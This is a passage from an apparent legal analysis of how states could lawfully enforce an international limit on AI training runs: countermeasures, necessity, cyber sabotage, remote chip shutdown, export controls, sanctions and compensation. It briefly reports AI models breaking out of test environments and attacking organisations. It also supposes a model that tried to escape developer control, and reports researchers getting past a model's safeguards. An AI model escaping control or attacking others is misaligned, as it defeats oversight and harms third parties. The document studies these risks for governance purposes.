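A state needs no legal justification for retorsion, which means showing displeasure through conduct that breaks none of its obligations. The International Law Commission (2007), the UN body that drafted the articles on state responsibility, lists as examples limits on diplomatic contact, various embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Enforcers could take all of these measures against the host state in Case 2, even if it never joined the AI treaty and has broken no promise.

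Treaties limit this freedom. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court held that a state may stop trading with another whenever it likes, unless it has committed to continue. It found that the American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention but did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Many states now have trade commitments to each other through the World Trade Organization (WTO), so an embargo usually has to fit an exception for national security. Governments have argued about the scope of that exception since at least 1982, when European countries and others banned imports from Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands.

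The larger weakness is that ending aid or expelling an ambassador does not directly stop a computation already under way, though it may change the government's mind in the weeks that remain. Export controls on chips and parts work earlier, before anyone can build the cluster.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing another government's assets despite a treaty that protects them. It becomes lawful because it answers that government's own breach. Articles 49 to 54 of the articles on state responsibility set the conditions:

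- The target state must actually have broken an obligation. A sincere mistake is no defence, so a state that misjudges the facts or the law is itself in the wrong.
- The aim must be to make the target comply, not to punish it. The measures must end when it does.
- The acting state must first call on the target to comply, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer for urgent steps that preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets that the target could otherwise move abroad.
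- The effects must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach is and which rights are at stake.
- As far as possible, the acting state must choose measures that it can reverse.
- No countermeasure may involve force or the threat of it, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats.

Two disputes show how international tribunals judge proportionality. In 1978 France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States ordered Air France's flights to Los Angeles suspended. The arbitrators accepted this response, although it would have cost the French side more, because an important principle of air transport was at stake as well as the money. In the other dispute, Hungary abandoned its part of a system of dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube,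 and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

By these standards, a temporary interruption of a forbidden training run looks like a good countermeasure. It stops the breach itself, and the developer can resume if the enforcers turn out to be wrong. Deleting the partly trained model would be harder to defend, because the developer might never recover months of work.

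But states can take countermeasures only in response to a breach. A host state in Case 2 that never joined the treaty has committed none, except perhaps of its duty of due diligence. If it has not breached that duty, interfering with the run would be the first wrongful act, and the host could take countermeasures against the enforcers. A binding Council resolution would immediately reverse the two sides' legal positions, even if it did not authorise force and contained no provision on cyber operations.

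A countermeasure excuses a wrong only towards the state that committed the original breach. A company may lose business as a side effect, and the International Law Commission accepts that states cannot entirely avoid this. However, if the enforcing states violate a duty they owe to a third state, perhaps one whose citizens use the same data centre, the host state's breach is no defence against that third state. Malicious software makes harm to third states a real danger. The cyber-law researcher Nuno Marques points out that Stuxnet spread beyond its intended target, and he regards such spread as a foreseeable risk.

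### States that have suffered no injury of their own

The right to take countermeasures belongs to an injured state, and it may not be obvious that a training run in one country has injured any other. Article 48 gives states that are not injured a lesser right to demand that a breach stop. Any member of a group may do so if the obligation protects the group's common interest, and any state may do so if the obligation is owed to the whole international community, as the ban on genocide is.

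Article 48 does not settle whether those states may also take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open which measures are lawful. The International Law Commission chose this wording in 2001 because it found the practice sparse and the law uncertain. Western governments had suspended airline landing rights against Poland and the Soviet Union in 1981 and against South Africa in 1986, although they were not themselves injured by martial law in Poland or by apartheid. In 1998 Britain stopped Yugoslav flights without giving the year's notice that its treaty required. It argued on moral and political grounds that President Milošević had forfeited the notice period, which suggests that it was unsure of its legal grounds.

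States have since acted more boldly. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies immobilised roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves over the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had not attacked any of them. Governments rarely described this as a countermeasure, so the practice has grown faster than agreement on its legal basis. States openly disagree about cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia announced that other states may take countermeasures to help an injured state, and France rejected the idea.

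Members of an AI treaty may be able to avoid the problem. Article 42 treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all of them with regard to performing the treaty. Disarmament agreements are the standard example, because each state disarms only on condition that the others do too. A ceiling on training has the same structure. A treaty that stated this expressly would leave much less room for dispute, and could also specify which countermeasures the parties accept.

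None of this would help a state outside the treaty. If the treaty has a dispute settlement procedure, its members must also keep following it while they take countermeasures.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the only one of these defences that can justify action against a state that has done nothing wrong. Article 25 allows a state to break an obligation when that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The peril need not come from an attack, so an accident can qualify. Necessity is therefore better suited than self-defence to the risk that developers will lose control of a system.

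The interest is the simplest element. It may belong to the acting state, its people or the international community as a whole. Human survival counts, and so would a lesser interest, such as keeping a country's power grid running.

Proving the peril is much harder. The International Law Commission requires a state to establish the peril objectively, and fear that it might occur is not enough. Hungary used this plea to defend its withdrawal from the Danube project, citing the risk to drinking water and wildlife. The Court rejected the plea but said that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Some scientific uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger.

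A count of chips would not be enough evidence here, just as it is not enough for self-defence. Tests showing that an earlier version of the same model had tried to escape its developers' control and nearly succeeded might be enough.

The act must also be the only way to avert the danger. The plea fails if there is any lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Alternatives include working through other states and international organisations. Enforcers with several weeks left to stop a training run would have to show that diplomacy, trade pressure and the Security Council had failed or plainly would fail. This gets easier to show as the deadline approaches, but it leaves less time to stop the run.

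Article 25 also requires that the act not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state or of the international community. Pausing one commercial cluster would rarely do that, but it could if the same building also housed the country's payment system or its hospital records.

A state that has contributed substantially to the peril cannot use the plea of necessity. The Court applied this rule against Hungary, which had helped bring about the situation it complained of. The rule creates a difficulty for the states most capable of acting. A government that had approved the sale of the chips to this site would probably fail. One whose companies had led the race to build such systems would face the same objection, although it could answer that general progress in AI is too remote from this particular training run. A country with no AI industry would be the least open to the objection,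 but it would probably also be the least able to act.

Necessity does not excuse force. The International Law Commission explains that Article 25 does not cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate. It regards the *Caroline* incident as really a case of necessity, but from a time when the law on force was quite different. Germany's use of necessity to justify invading Belgium in 1914 shows why the drafters were cautious.

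Britain's bombing of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, an apparent counterexample, has little in common with bombing a working data centre in a foreign country. The tanker ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil. When other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the rest, and no state protested. But the wreck lay in no other country's territory, no government was defending it, and oil was already spilling into the sea.

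Even a successful plea of necessity excuses a breach only while the peril lasts, and under Article 27 the acting state may still have to compensate others for their material losses. Having to pay for two weeks of lost computing time would presumably not deter a government that sincerely believed it was preventing a global catastrophe.

Necessity could therefore excuse a short, non-destructive interruption of a training run if the interrupting state had unusually strong evidence. The plea would almost certainly fail if the state knew only that the run exceeded a size limit.

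### Sabotaging a rival's research

If no defence applies, enforcers can still argue that a careful enough cyber operation breaks no rule and so needs no defence. *“Attacking” Big Data*, by the American law professors Corn and Jensen (2023), gives the fullest version of this argument. It examines whether the United States could lawfully slow China's progress in AI by interfering with Chinese developers' training data.

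After ruling out self-defence, they also find that in most cases China's research is not a prohibited intervention in American affairs, so there is no breach to justify countermeasures.

Corn and Jensen then argue that the United States may not need a justification. In their summary for the Lieber Institute, they write that no rule makes either cyber sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself. Corrupting data is unlikely to amount to a use of force. They leave open whether it would break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. An operation meant to dictate China's choices, or to take away a protected prerogative, might be coercive, while a narrower one might not be. They want lawyers to decide case by case, and they stress that they are not recommending such operations.

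International law has no agreed definition of coercion. Most of the Tallinn experts defined it as forcing a state to act, or not to act, against its will. A minority thought it was enough to deprive the state of control over the matter, and the Australian Army Research Centre notes that Australia takes a similar view. Under the majority's narrower definition, secretly corrupting a private company's data may not be coercion, because it doesn't change the government's decisions.

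This argument fits enforcement of a limit less well than it fits general rivalry, because enforcement is meant to make a state or company stop something. If the host never accepted the limit, it is still free to decide whether to allow training, and an operation designed to override that decision looks coercive on either reading. A host that joined the treaty has given up that freedom, so the objection is much weaker.

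Another obstacle is sovereignty. Many governments believe that a cyber operation can violate a state's territorial sovereignty even if it involves neither force nor coercion. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts their positions into three groups:

| Position | Who holds it | Result if outsiders pause a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a violation | The African Union (55 states), France, Austria | Unlawful from the moment of entry |
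| A violation needs physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions | The Tallinn Manual and most Western states | Probably unlawful, because the cluster stops working |
| Sovereignty is not yet a separate rule in cyberspace | The United Kingdom | Lawful unless it is force or prohibited intervention |

The United States has avoided choosing a position, saying only that such an operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances". Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the strictest position. The number of states that now hold it supports his view, but customary law also depends on what states do. Several governments that champion sovereignty, including China's and Russia's, are regularly accused of breaking into foreign networks. Because they deny it, these alleged intrusions do not weaken the rule.

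He also points out that a government that sees nothing unlawful in quiet intrusions abroad has no clear legal complaint when someone steals or corrupts its own models. The United States has more to lose in this way than any other country. If Washington adopted Corn and Jensen's argument to slow Chinese research, Beijing could use the same argument to justify operations against American laboratories.

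Secrecy is also a problem if the enforcers need countermeasures as a fallback, because they must first call on the host to comply, and an open demand is hard to combine with a covert operation. Britain does not accept that a state must always give notice before a cyber countermeasure, since a warning could ruin the operation and reveal how it works. Even without notice, a countermeasure still requires a prior breach by the host.

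### Chips that need permission to run

Controls built into chips could let enforcers stop their use without breaking into computer systems. One design would give each chip a secure component that checks for a digital licence, valid for a set period or number of operations. When the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop until the issuer renewed it. A chip with a remote switch would instead keep running until it received an authenticated command to stop.

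If the host state agreed beforehand to a system for disabling AI chips, Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows other states to use it within the agreed terms. An agreement to disable clusters that exceed a compute ceiling, for example, would not cover switching off a whole country's chips during a trade dispute. The Commission drafted a matching rule for acts by international organisations, so a future AI agency could operate the system itself.

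Without that agreement, letting a licence lapse is probably retorsion, unless a trade treaty or an earlier promise to the host requires renewal. It is an omission, since the issuer is in its own country and declines to send something, much as a government may refuse to sell spare parts. Sending a stop command, by contrast, is an act that changes how equipment behaves on foreign territory, so it raises the same questions about sovereignty and intervention as any other cyber operation.

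The seller could reply that the buyer accepted the switch when it signed the contract. That may defeat a claim by the company, but a private buyer cannot consent on behalf of its government. A host state that knew about the switch and still let the chips in has a weaker complaint than one that discovered it only when the machines stopped working. Under the strict view of sovereignty, the answer depends on whether "unauthorised" means without the owner's permission or without the state's, and governments have not said which they mean.

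Both designs have a practical advantage over most other measures because they leave the hardware intact and are easy to reverse. For the same reasons, they would also satisfy the conditions for countermeasures if the host had broken an obligation.

### A refusing host and a secret government project

In Case 2, the host state never joined the treaty. The enforcers may end aid, restrict trade where their treaties permit, and let licences lapse. Interrupting the run remotely would be lawful only if sovereignty is not a separate rule and the operation is not coercive. It is very hard to avoid coercion when the aim is to overrule the host. Necessity might excuse the interruption if the evidence is strong. Without such evidence, interrupting the run would probably be a wrong against the host, although not one that entitles it to respond with force.

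If the host did join, its refusal to act is a breach, and the enforcers have many more options. They could demand compliance, give notice, freeze state assets and suspend air links within days. If that failed, they could pause the run, preferably openly, because a government that discovers an unexplained intrusion may suspect something worse.

In Case 3 the enforcers already have a breach to answer, and they can take the same steps. The target makes this harder, because military character is one of the Tallinn factors, and France's example of force is an intrusion into military systems that weakens national defence. The same two-week pause that would probably fall below force in a company's data centre might therefore count as force on a ministry's cluster, and a countermeasure cannot lawfully involve force. The ministry could also see the intrusion as the start of a wider attack.

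Licensed chips would avoid this danger, since the host would have agreed to the mechanism when it joined. But a government that planned to hide a training run would try to obtain chips that lack the mechanism.

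## Private developers: acting through the state that governs them

The developers in Cases 1, 2 and 4 are companies, and a treaty does not normally bind a company. If an international body told a laboratory to stop a training run, the laboratory would normally have to obey only if national law required it to. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, describes two ways to bind companies. Each treaty member can write the limit into domestic law or, less commonly, the treaty can place duties on companies directly. Even with direct duties, Baker expects states to do most of the enforcement.

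National courts can refuse to enforce an international ruling if no domestic law gives it effect. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not informed some fifty Mexican prisoners on death row of their right to contact their consulate, and it required a review of their cases. One of them, José Medellín, asked the US Supreme Court to enforce that judgment. The Court held in 2008 that the judgment bound the United States under international law, but that American courts could not apply it until Congress passed a statute. Texas executed Medellín that August. In any country with a similar rule, an order from an international AI agency would also need a domestic statute before courts could enforce it.

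In a rare exception under the law of the sea, companies that want to explore the deep seabed for minerals sign contracts directly with the International Seabed Authority, whose Council can order them to suspend work to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The Authority has this power because the deep seabed belongs to no state, so companies need the Authority's permission to explore there. AI developers need permission only from the host state, but an AI agency could gain comparable power over them if it controlled something they could not do without, such as the licences that keep their chips running.

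### The chain of authority in Case 1

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for the domestic law. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. It must not permit the forbidden activity in any place under its control. Each member must also set up a national authority, report its laws to the treaty organisation and give other members legal assistance.

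National statutes set out the details. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* statute gives inspectors powers of entry and search, provides for seizure and forfeiture, and rules out superior orders as a defence. The checklist for legislators from the OPCW, which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, adds a duty on companies to report whatever the state has to declare. An AI statute would depend heavily on that duty, because a government cannot stop a training run it doesn't know about.

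In Case 1 the steps would be these:

1. The treaty sets the ceiling on computation and binds the host state.
2. The host state's statute makes it an offence to train above the ceiling without approval, and gives a national authority the power to issue orders.
3. The authority orders the developer to stop. It also orders the owner of the chips to cut off the developer's access, which the owner can do even if the developer refuses.
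4. Either company can challenge its order in court.
5. If they disobey, police enter with a warrant, shut down the cluster and seize the chips. A court decides later whether the state may keep them.

If a judge suspends the order at step 4 while considering the case, the training run may finish before the judgment. The statute should therefore make a stop order take effect immediately and guarantee a hearing within days. Deleting the model or forfeiting the chips should wait until the judge has ruled.

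Courts can also read a statute more narrowly than the government hoped. US federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she put irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not clearly extended the statute to a local assault of this kind. A numerical threshold is easier to apply than the definition of a chemical weapon, but a developer could still argue that two linked runs count separately, or that it was only improving an existing model. The statute has to settle such points in advance.

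### Halt powers that exist or are on the table

Most of governments' current powers concern the release and use of finished models and would do little about a training run in progress.

The European Union has the most developed system. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are models capable of many kinds of task. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself with access to the source code, and then require measures. *Article 93* (European Commission) lists these measures, which include reducing a serious systemic risk and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The article says the Commission may "request" them, but the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15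 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run. The Commission would have little power over a developer that trained a model in Europe but never offered it there.

The Commission may soon test how far its powers extend before a model is released. In late August it sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It is now considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over models that broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal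 research. If that argument succeeds, companies will be accountable under the Act for some of their internal research.

The United States has no comparable statute, yet in June 2026 a government directive led Anthropic to take its best models offline in a day. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter restricting foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

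The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but still trained a new filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The letter worked quickly because Anthropic complied before disputing it, but its legal basis was weaker than that speed suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm considers both uses novel, since the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology or used the second ground to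 require licences worldwide. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the directive set aside.

The letter also did not restrict training, although a ban on access by foreign staff could slow a laboratory that uses its best model to help build the next one. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

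In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and the bill would override some state laws.

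Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The Commerce Department's action in June supports his argument, since the department acted without asking a judge. Anthropic has said it will revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

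A test of imminent harm would be a poor way to implement an international limit on training. In Case 1 the run still has weeks to go, so there is no finished model to evaluate and a judge might well refuse the order. The host state would then breach the treaty because its own law set a stricter condition for stopping a run than the treaty did. An implementing statute needs a test that officials can apply to an unfinished run, such as the amount of computation.

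In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made proposals closer to what such a treaty would need. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed giving government the power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

Some plaintiffs are asking American judges to stop AI development under existing laws. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit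 groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. Eight more states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

These suits matter because a court can issue an interim order long before a legislature could pass a statute. But the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that laws written for ordinary commerce cover a disaster that has not happened. An order would also bind only the companies in the case, so a competitor could keep training.

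### When a company's run counts as the state's own

All of this assumes that the run belongs to the company. If the government controls it closely enough, international law treats the run as the state's own conduct, and Case 2 becomes much more like Case 3. The rules of attribution draw the line. Registering a company, taxing it or even owning it does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. The articles on state responsibility require one of the following:

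- The actor is an organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army (Article 4).
- The law gives the actor governmental powers, and it is using them at the time (Article 5). A private firm that runs a prison is a standard example.
- The actor is following the state's instructions, or acting under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

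Lawyers argue most about how much control Article 8 requires. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but would not attribute their abuses to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations in question. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a looser test, which required only overall control of an armed group. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia. Enforcers would therefore have to show that the government controlled the particular training run, not just that it had a close relationship with the laboratory.

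If a defence ministry buys access to a laboratory's finished models, it is a customer, and the training remains private conduct. If it commissions a model at a size above the ceiling, it has instructed the company to commit the breach, and Article 8 applies. Whether the state is responsible could therefore depend on the wording of the contract, which enforcers may never see.

A laboratory under state direction is easier to classify. If officials choose the project, allocate the chips and decide when training starts, the training run is attributable to the state, even if the laboratory is nominally private. A government shareholding alone would not prove this, but the International Law Commission accepts attribution where a state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result.

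If a government knows about a forbidden run and only tolerates it, the run remains a private act unless the government adopts it. The closest precedent is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the militants had not at first acted for Iran, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and decided to continue it. By that standard, a president's praise for a laboratory would probably not make its run an act of the state, but an announcement that the nation would keep the cluster running in defiance of the treaty probably would.

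A well-drafted treaty can largely remove the need to attribute a developer's conduct to the state. If it copies the duty in Article VII not to permit forbidden activity, a member that tolerates a forbidden training run has broken its own promise, and enforcers do not have to prove who ordered the run. Attribution still matters if a state has promised only not to train such models itself, and whenever another state claims to be acting in self-defence.

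### The host state's duty of due diligence

A state that never joined the treaty may still owe other states a duty of care. The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided that clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a company owned the smelter, and it prescribed controls on how the company ran it.

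The *Corfu Channel* case extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court reasoned that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

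In July 2025 the Court applied the duty to climate change in a unanimous advisory opinion. It described the standard of care as stringent and rejected scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protective measures. A state can commit a wrong by failing to regulate private companies, and the Court's examples include granting licences for fossil fuel exploration and subsidising fossil fuels. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, so its responsibility does not depend on attributing the company's emissions to it. But the duty is one of conduct, so a government that took all reasonable steps has not breached it, even if serious harm follows.

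The climate opinion concerns damage to the environment, so the point about exploration licences may not apply to data centre permits. According to a Just Security article on AI agents, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow the development of such agents on their territory. Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. A UN group of government experts listed a version of it in 2015 among voluntary norms.

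The host state must also have been able to foresee the danger. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. These warnings are also evidence that the danger was foreseeable, because a government can hardly plead ignorance if the head of the company it hosts has publicly described the risk of catastrophe.

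At present, the duty of due diligence probably requires a host state to find out what large developers are doing, make them test and secure their models, and keep some legal means of stopping a run that becomes dangerous. The state would have a weak defence if it did nothing after another state sent it solid evidence about a particular run. Due diligence therefore gives enforcers in Case 2 a good basis for demanding information and safeguards, and in an extreme case a halt, but not for enforcing the treaty's ceiling.

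### Export controls on chips and cloud services

A government with no authority over the developer may have authority over its suppliers. The US Commerce Department regularly sends private letters to American exporters telling them they need a licence to sell chips or chip-making equipment to a particular Chinese customer, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. Treaty members could deny chips to a defiant company in the same way. Baker suggests a joint system like the one Western states used to coordinate their embargo on the Soviet bloc.

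American rules also apply to foreign suppliers. In 2020 the United States began requiring foreign chipmakers that used American equipment to get a licence before making chips for Huawei, a Chinese technology company. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, then stopped taking Huawei's orders. The United States could enforce the rule without acting in Taiwan because TSMC depended on American tools.

Allies have resisted this kind of control. In June 1982 the Reagan administration banned European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments called the ban unlawful, Britain ordered several companies to ignore it, and the administration withdrew it after five months. A treaty would reduce this resistance, because each supplier state would apply its own law to its own companies.

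Cutting off cloud access stops a developer that is already running a cluster much faster than a chip embargo would, because the developer loses the rented chips as soon as their owner closes the account. It is less certain that American export law allows this. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The June letter to Anthropic was based on the opposite view. If courts uphold that reading, the department could order an American cloud company to cut off a foreign developer without a new law.

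### Sanctions lists and the *Kadi* limit

Governments can also put a company and its executives on a sanctions list, either through the Security Council or on their own. Listing normally freezes their assets and forbids others to do business with them. A listed developer could lose its bank, insurers and parts suppliers within days. Governments would rarely need this in Case 1, unless the developer kept its money in a third country and ignored the host state's courts.

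The main legal limit comes from the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda and the European Union froze his assets, but neither body showed him the evidence. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, because he had no chance to defend himself and had lost the use of his property without a fair procedure. The court did not rule on the UN resolution itself, but it held that the EU could not carry out the resolution in a way that violated fundamental rights.

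The Union gave Kadi a short summary of reasons and listed him again. He won again in 2013, when the Court of Justice required the authorities to state individual and specific reasons, and to support at least one sufficient reason with evidence if he challenged it. By then the UN had removed him from its own list after a review by an ombudsperson. The Security Council had created the ombudsperson's office in 2009, partly in response to such cases.

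The *Kadi* standard should be easier to meet for an AI company than it was for an alleged financier of terrorism. The statement of reasons could identify the site, the estimated computation and the missing approval, and the company's own records could confirm or refute these claims. Intelligence sources would be harder to use, because a court may refuse to rely on material that the company cannot answer. Sanctions on executives also need separate reasons, since it would be hard to justify freezing the savings of a finance director who had no say over the training run.

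American courts have also been sceptical of thin evidence. In January 2021 the Defense Department named Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a Chinese military company, a label that would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included Xiaomi's spending on AI and 5G and a state award to the company's founder. A federal judge blocked the measure that March, and the department later removed Xiaomi from the list.

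### Property, compensation and arbitration

A host state that stops a training run may owe compensation. In Europe, companies can invoke the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between taking property, which usually calls for compensation, and controlling its use, which often does not. An order to pause a training run is clearly control of use. Permanently seizing the chips looks more like a taking, unless the state is confiscating the tools of an offence.

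In Case 1 the chips belong to a second company that may have done nothing wrong. The European Court of Human Rights decided a similar case in 1986. A German firm had sold gold coins to two men who paid with a worthless cheque and tried to smuggle the coins into Britain. British customs kept the coins. The court found no violation even though the firm was innocent, but it expected the authorities to consider how careful the owner had been. A cloud company that ignored signs of a forbidden run would therefore have a weaker claim than one that had checked its customer.

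Foreign investors can also bring claims against the host state before arbitrators, without help from their own government, under more than 2,000 investment treaties. They usually allege expropriation or unfair treatment. States have a good defence when they apply a general rule for a public purpose and through a fair procedure. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed about $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with its product, and lost completely in 2005. The arbitrators considered it important that nobody had promised Methanex that the rules would stay the same.

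Many governments promise stable regulation to attract data centres. If the host state had guaranteed the site ten years of stable regulation and then joined an AI treaty, its defence in arbitration would be weaker. Domestic courts can also require compensation for a general ban. After Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, its constitutional court held that some of the operators were entitled to compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion.

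Some investment treaties contain an exception for essential security interests, but arbitrators may examine how much of a measure it covers. India cancelled a satellite contract in 2011 and claimed it needed the radio frequencies for defence. In 2016, a tribunal accepted this for only 60% of the frequencies and held India liable for the rest. National security measures in the chip industry are already producing larger claims. The Chinese owner of a Dutch semiconductor manufacturer is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands, as Turner (2026) reports in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*.

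How much the state might have to pay depends mostly on whether it pauses the run or keeps the hardware. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 150,000 H100s would cost roughly $4.7 billion. If the owner rents them out at an assumed $2 an hour each, a two-week pause would cost it about $100 million in rental income.

A Security Council order would give the host state a strong answer to these claims, under the reasoning in the Lockerbie case. An ordinary AI treaty does not have the same priority over other treaties. It can override older investment treaties between its own members if its text clearly provides for this, but it cannot override a treaty between the host state and a non-member whose companies own the data centre. Arbitration takes years and almost always ends in an award of money, so it would not restart the training run. The prospect of a multibillion-dollar award could still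 make a small host state hesitate during the few weeks that matter, and an AI treaty could address this by having all its members share the cost.

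## Private developers in a state that refuses, or at sea

Article 2(4) and the ban on foreign policing protect a state's whole territory, including the private buildings on it. In Case 2, a raid on the company's building would therefore be an act against the host state, even though the enforcers' complaint is about the company.

In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer on board. The ship was private and British-registered, but New Zealand had a claim of its own because the attack took place in its waters. France and New Zealand asked the UN Secretary-General to settle the dispute, and in 1986 he ruled that France must apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million.

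A host state's own misconduct does not give outsiders the right to enter its territory either. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the mine explosions, but it also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty three weeks later, when the Royal Navy swept the channel without permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence. Enforcers who broke into a data centre to copy its records would be in much the same position, even if the records proved that the host had lied.

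The enforcers can therefore justify a raid only if they have a right to use force against the company itself or to police it where it is.

### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some governments claim that they may use force against a private group in a country that is not itself attacking them. Their argument runs like this:

1. A private group has carried out an armed attack on a state, or is about to.
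2. Article 51 does not specify who must commit the attack, so the victim may defend itself against the group even if the rules of attribution make no state responsible.
3. The state where the group is based is unwilling or unable to stop it.
4. The victim may therefore use necessary and proportionate force there, aimed at the group.

In *Unwilling or Unable*, the American law professor Ashley Deeks traced the "unwilling or unable" test to the law of neutrality, which lets a country at war attack enemy forces sheltering in a neutral country that will not or cannot expel them. Opinio Juris' *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (2011) objects that neutrality law applies only to wars between states. Deeks accepts this and relies on an analogy. She also found that states and scholars had hardly discussed what the test requires, even though it lets one country use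 force inside another.

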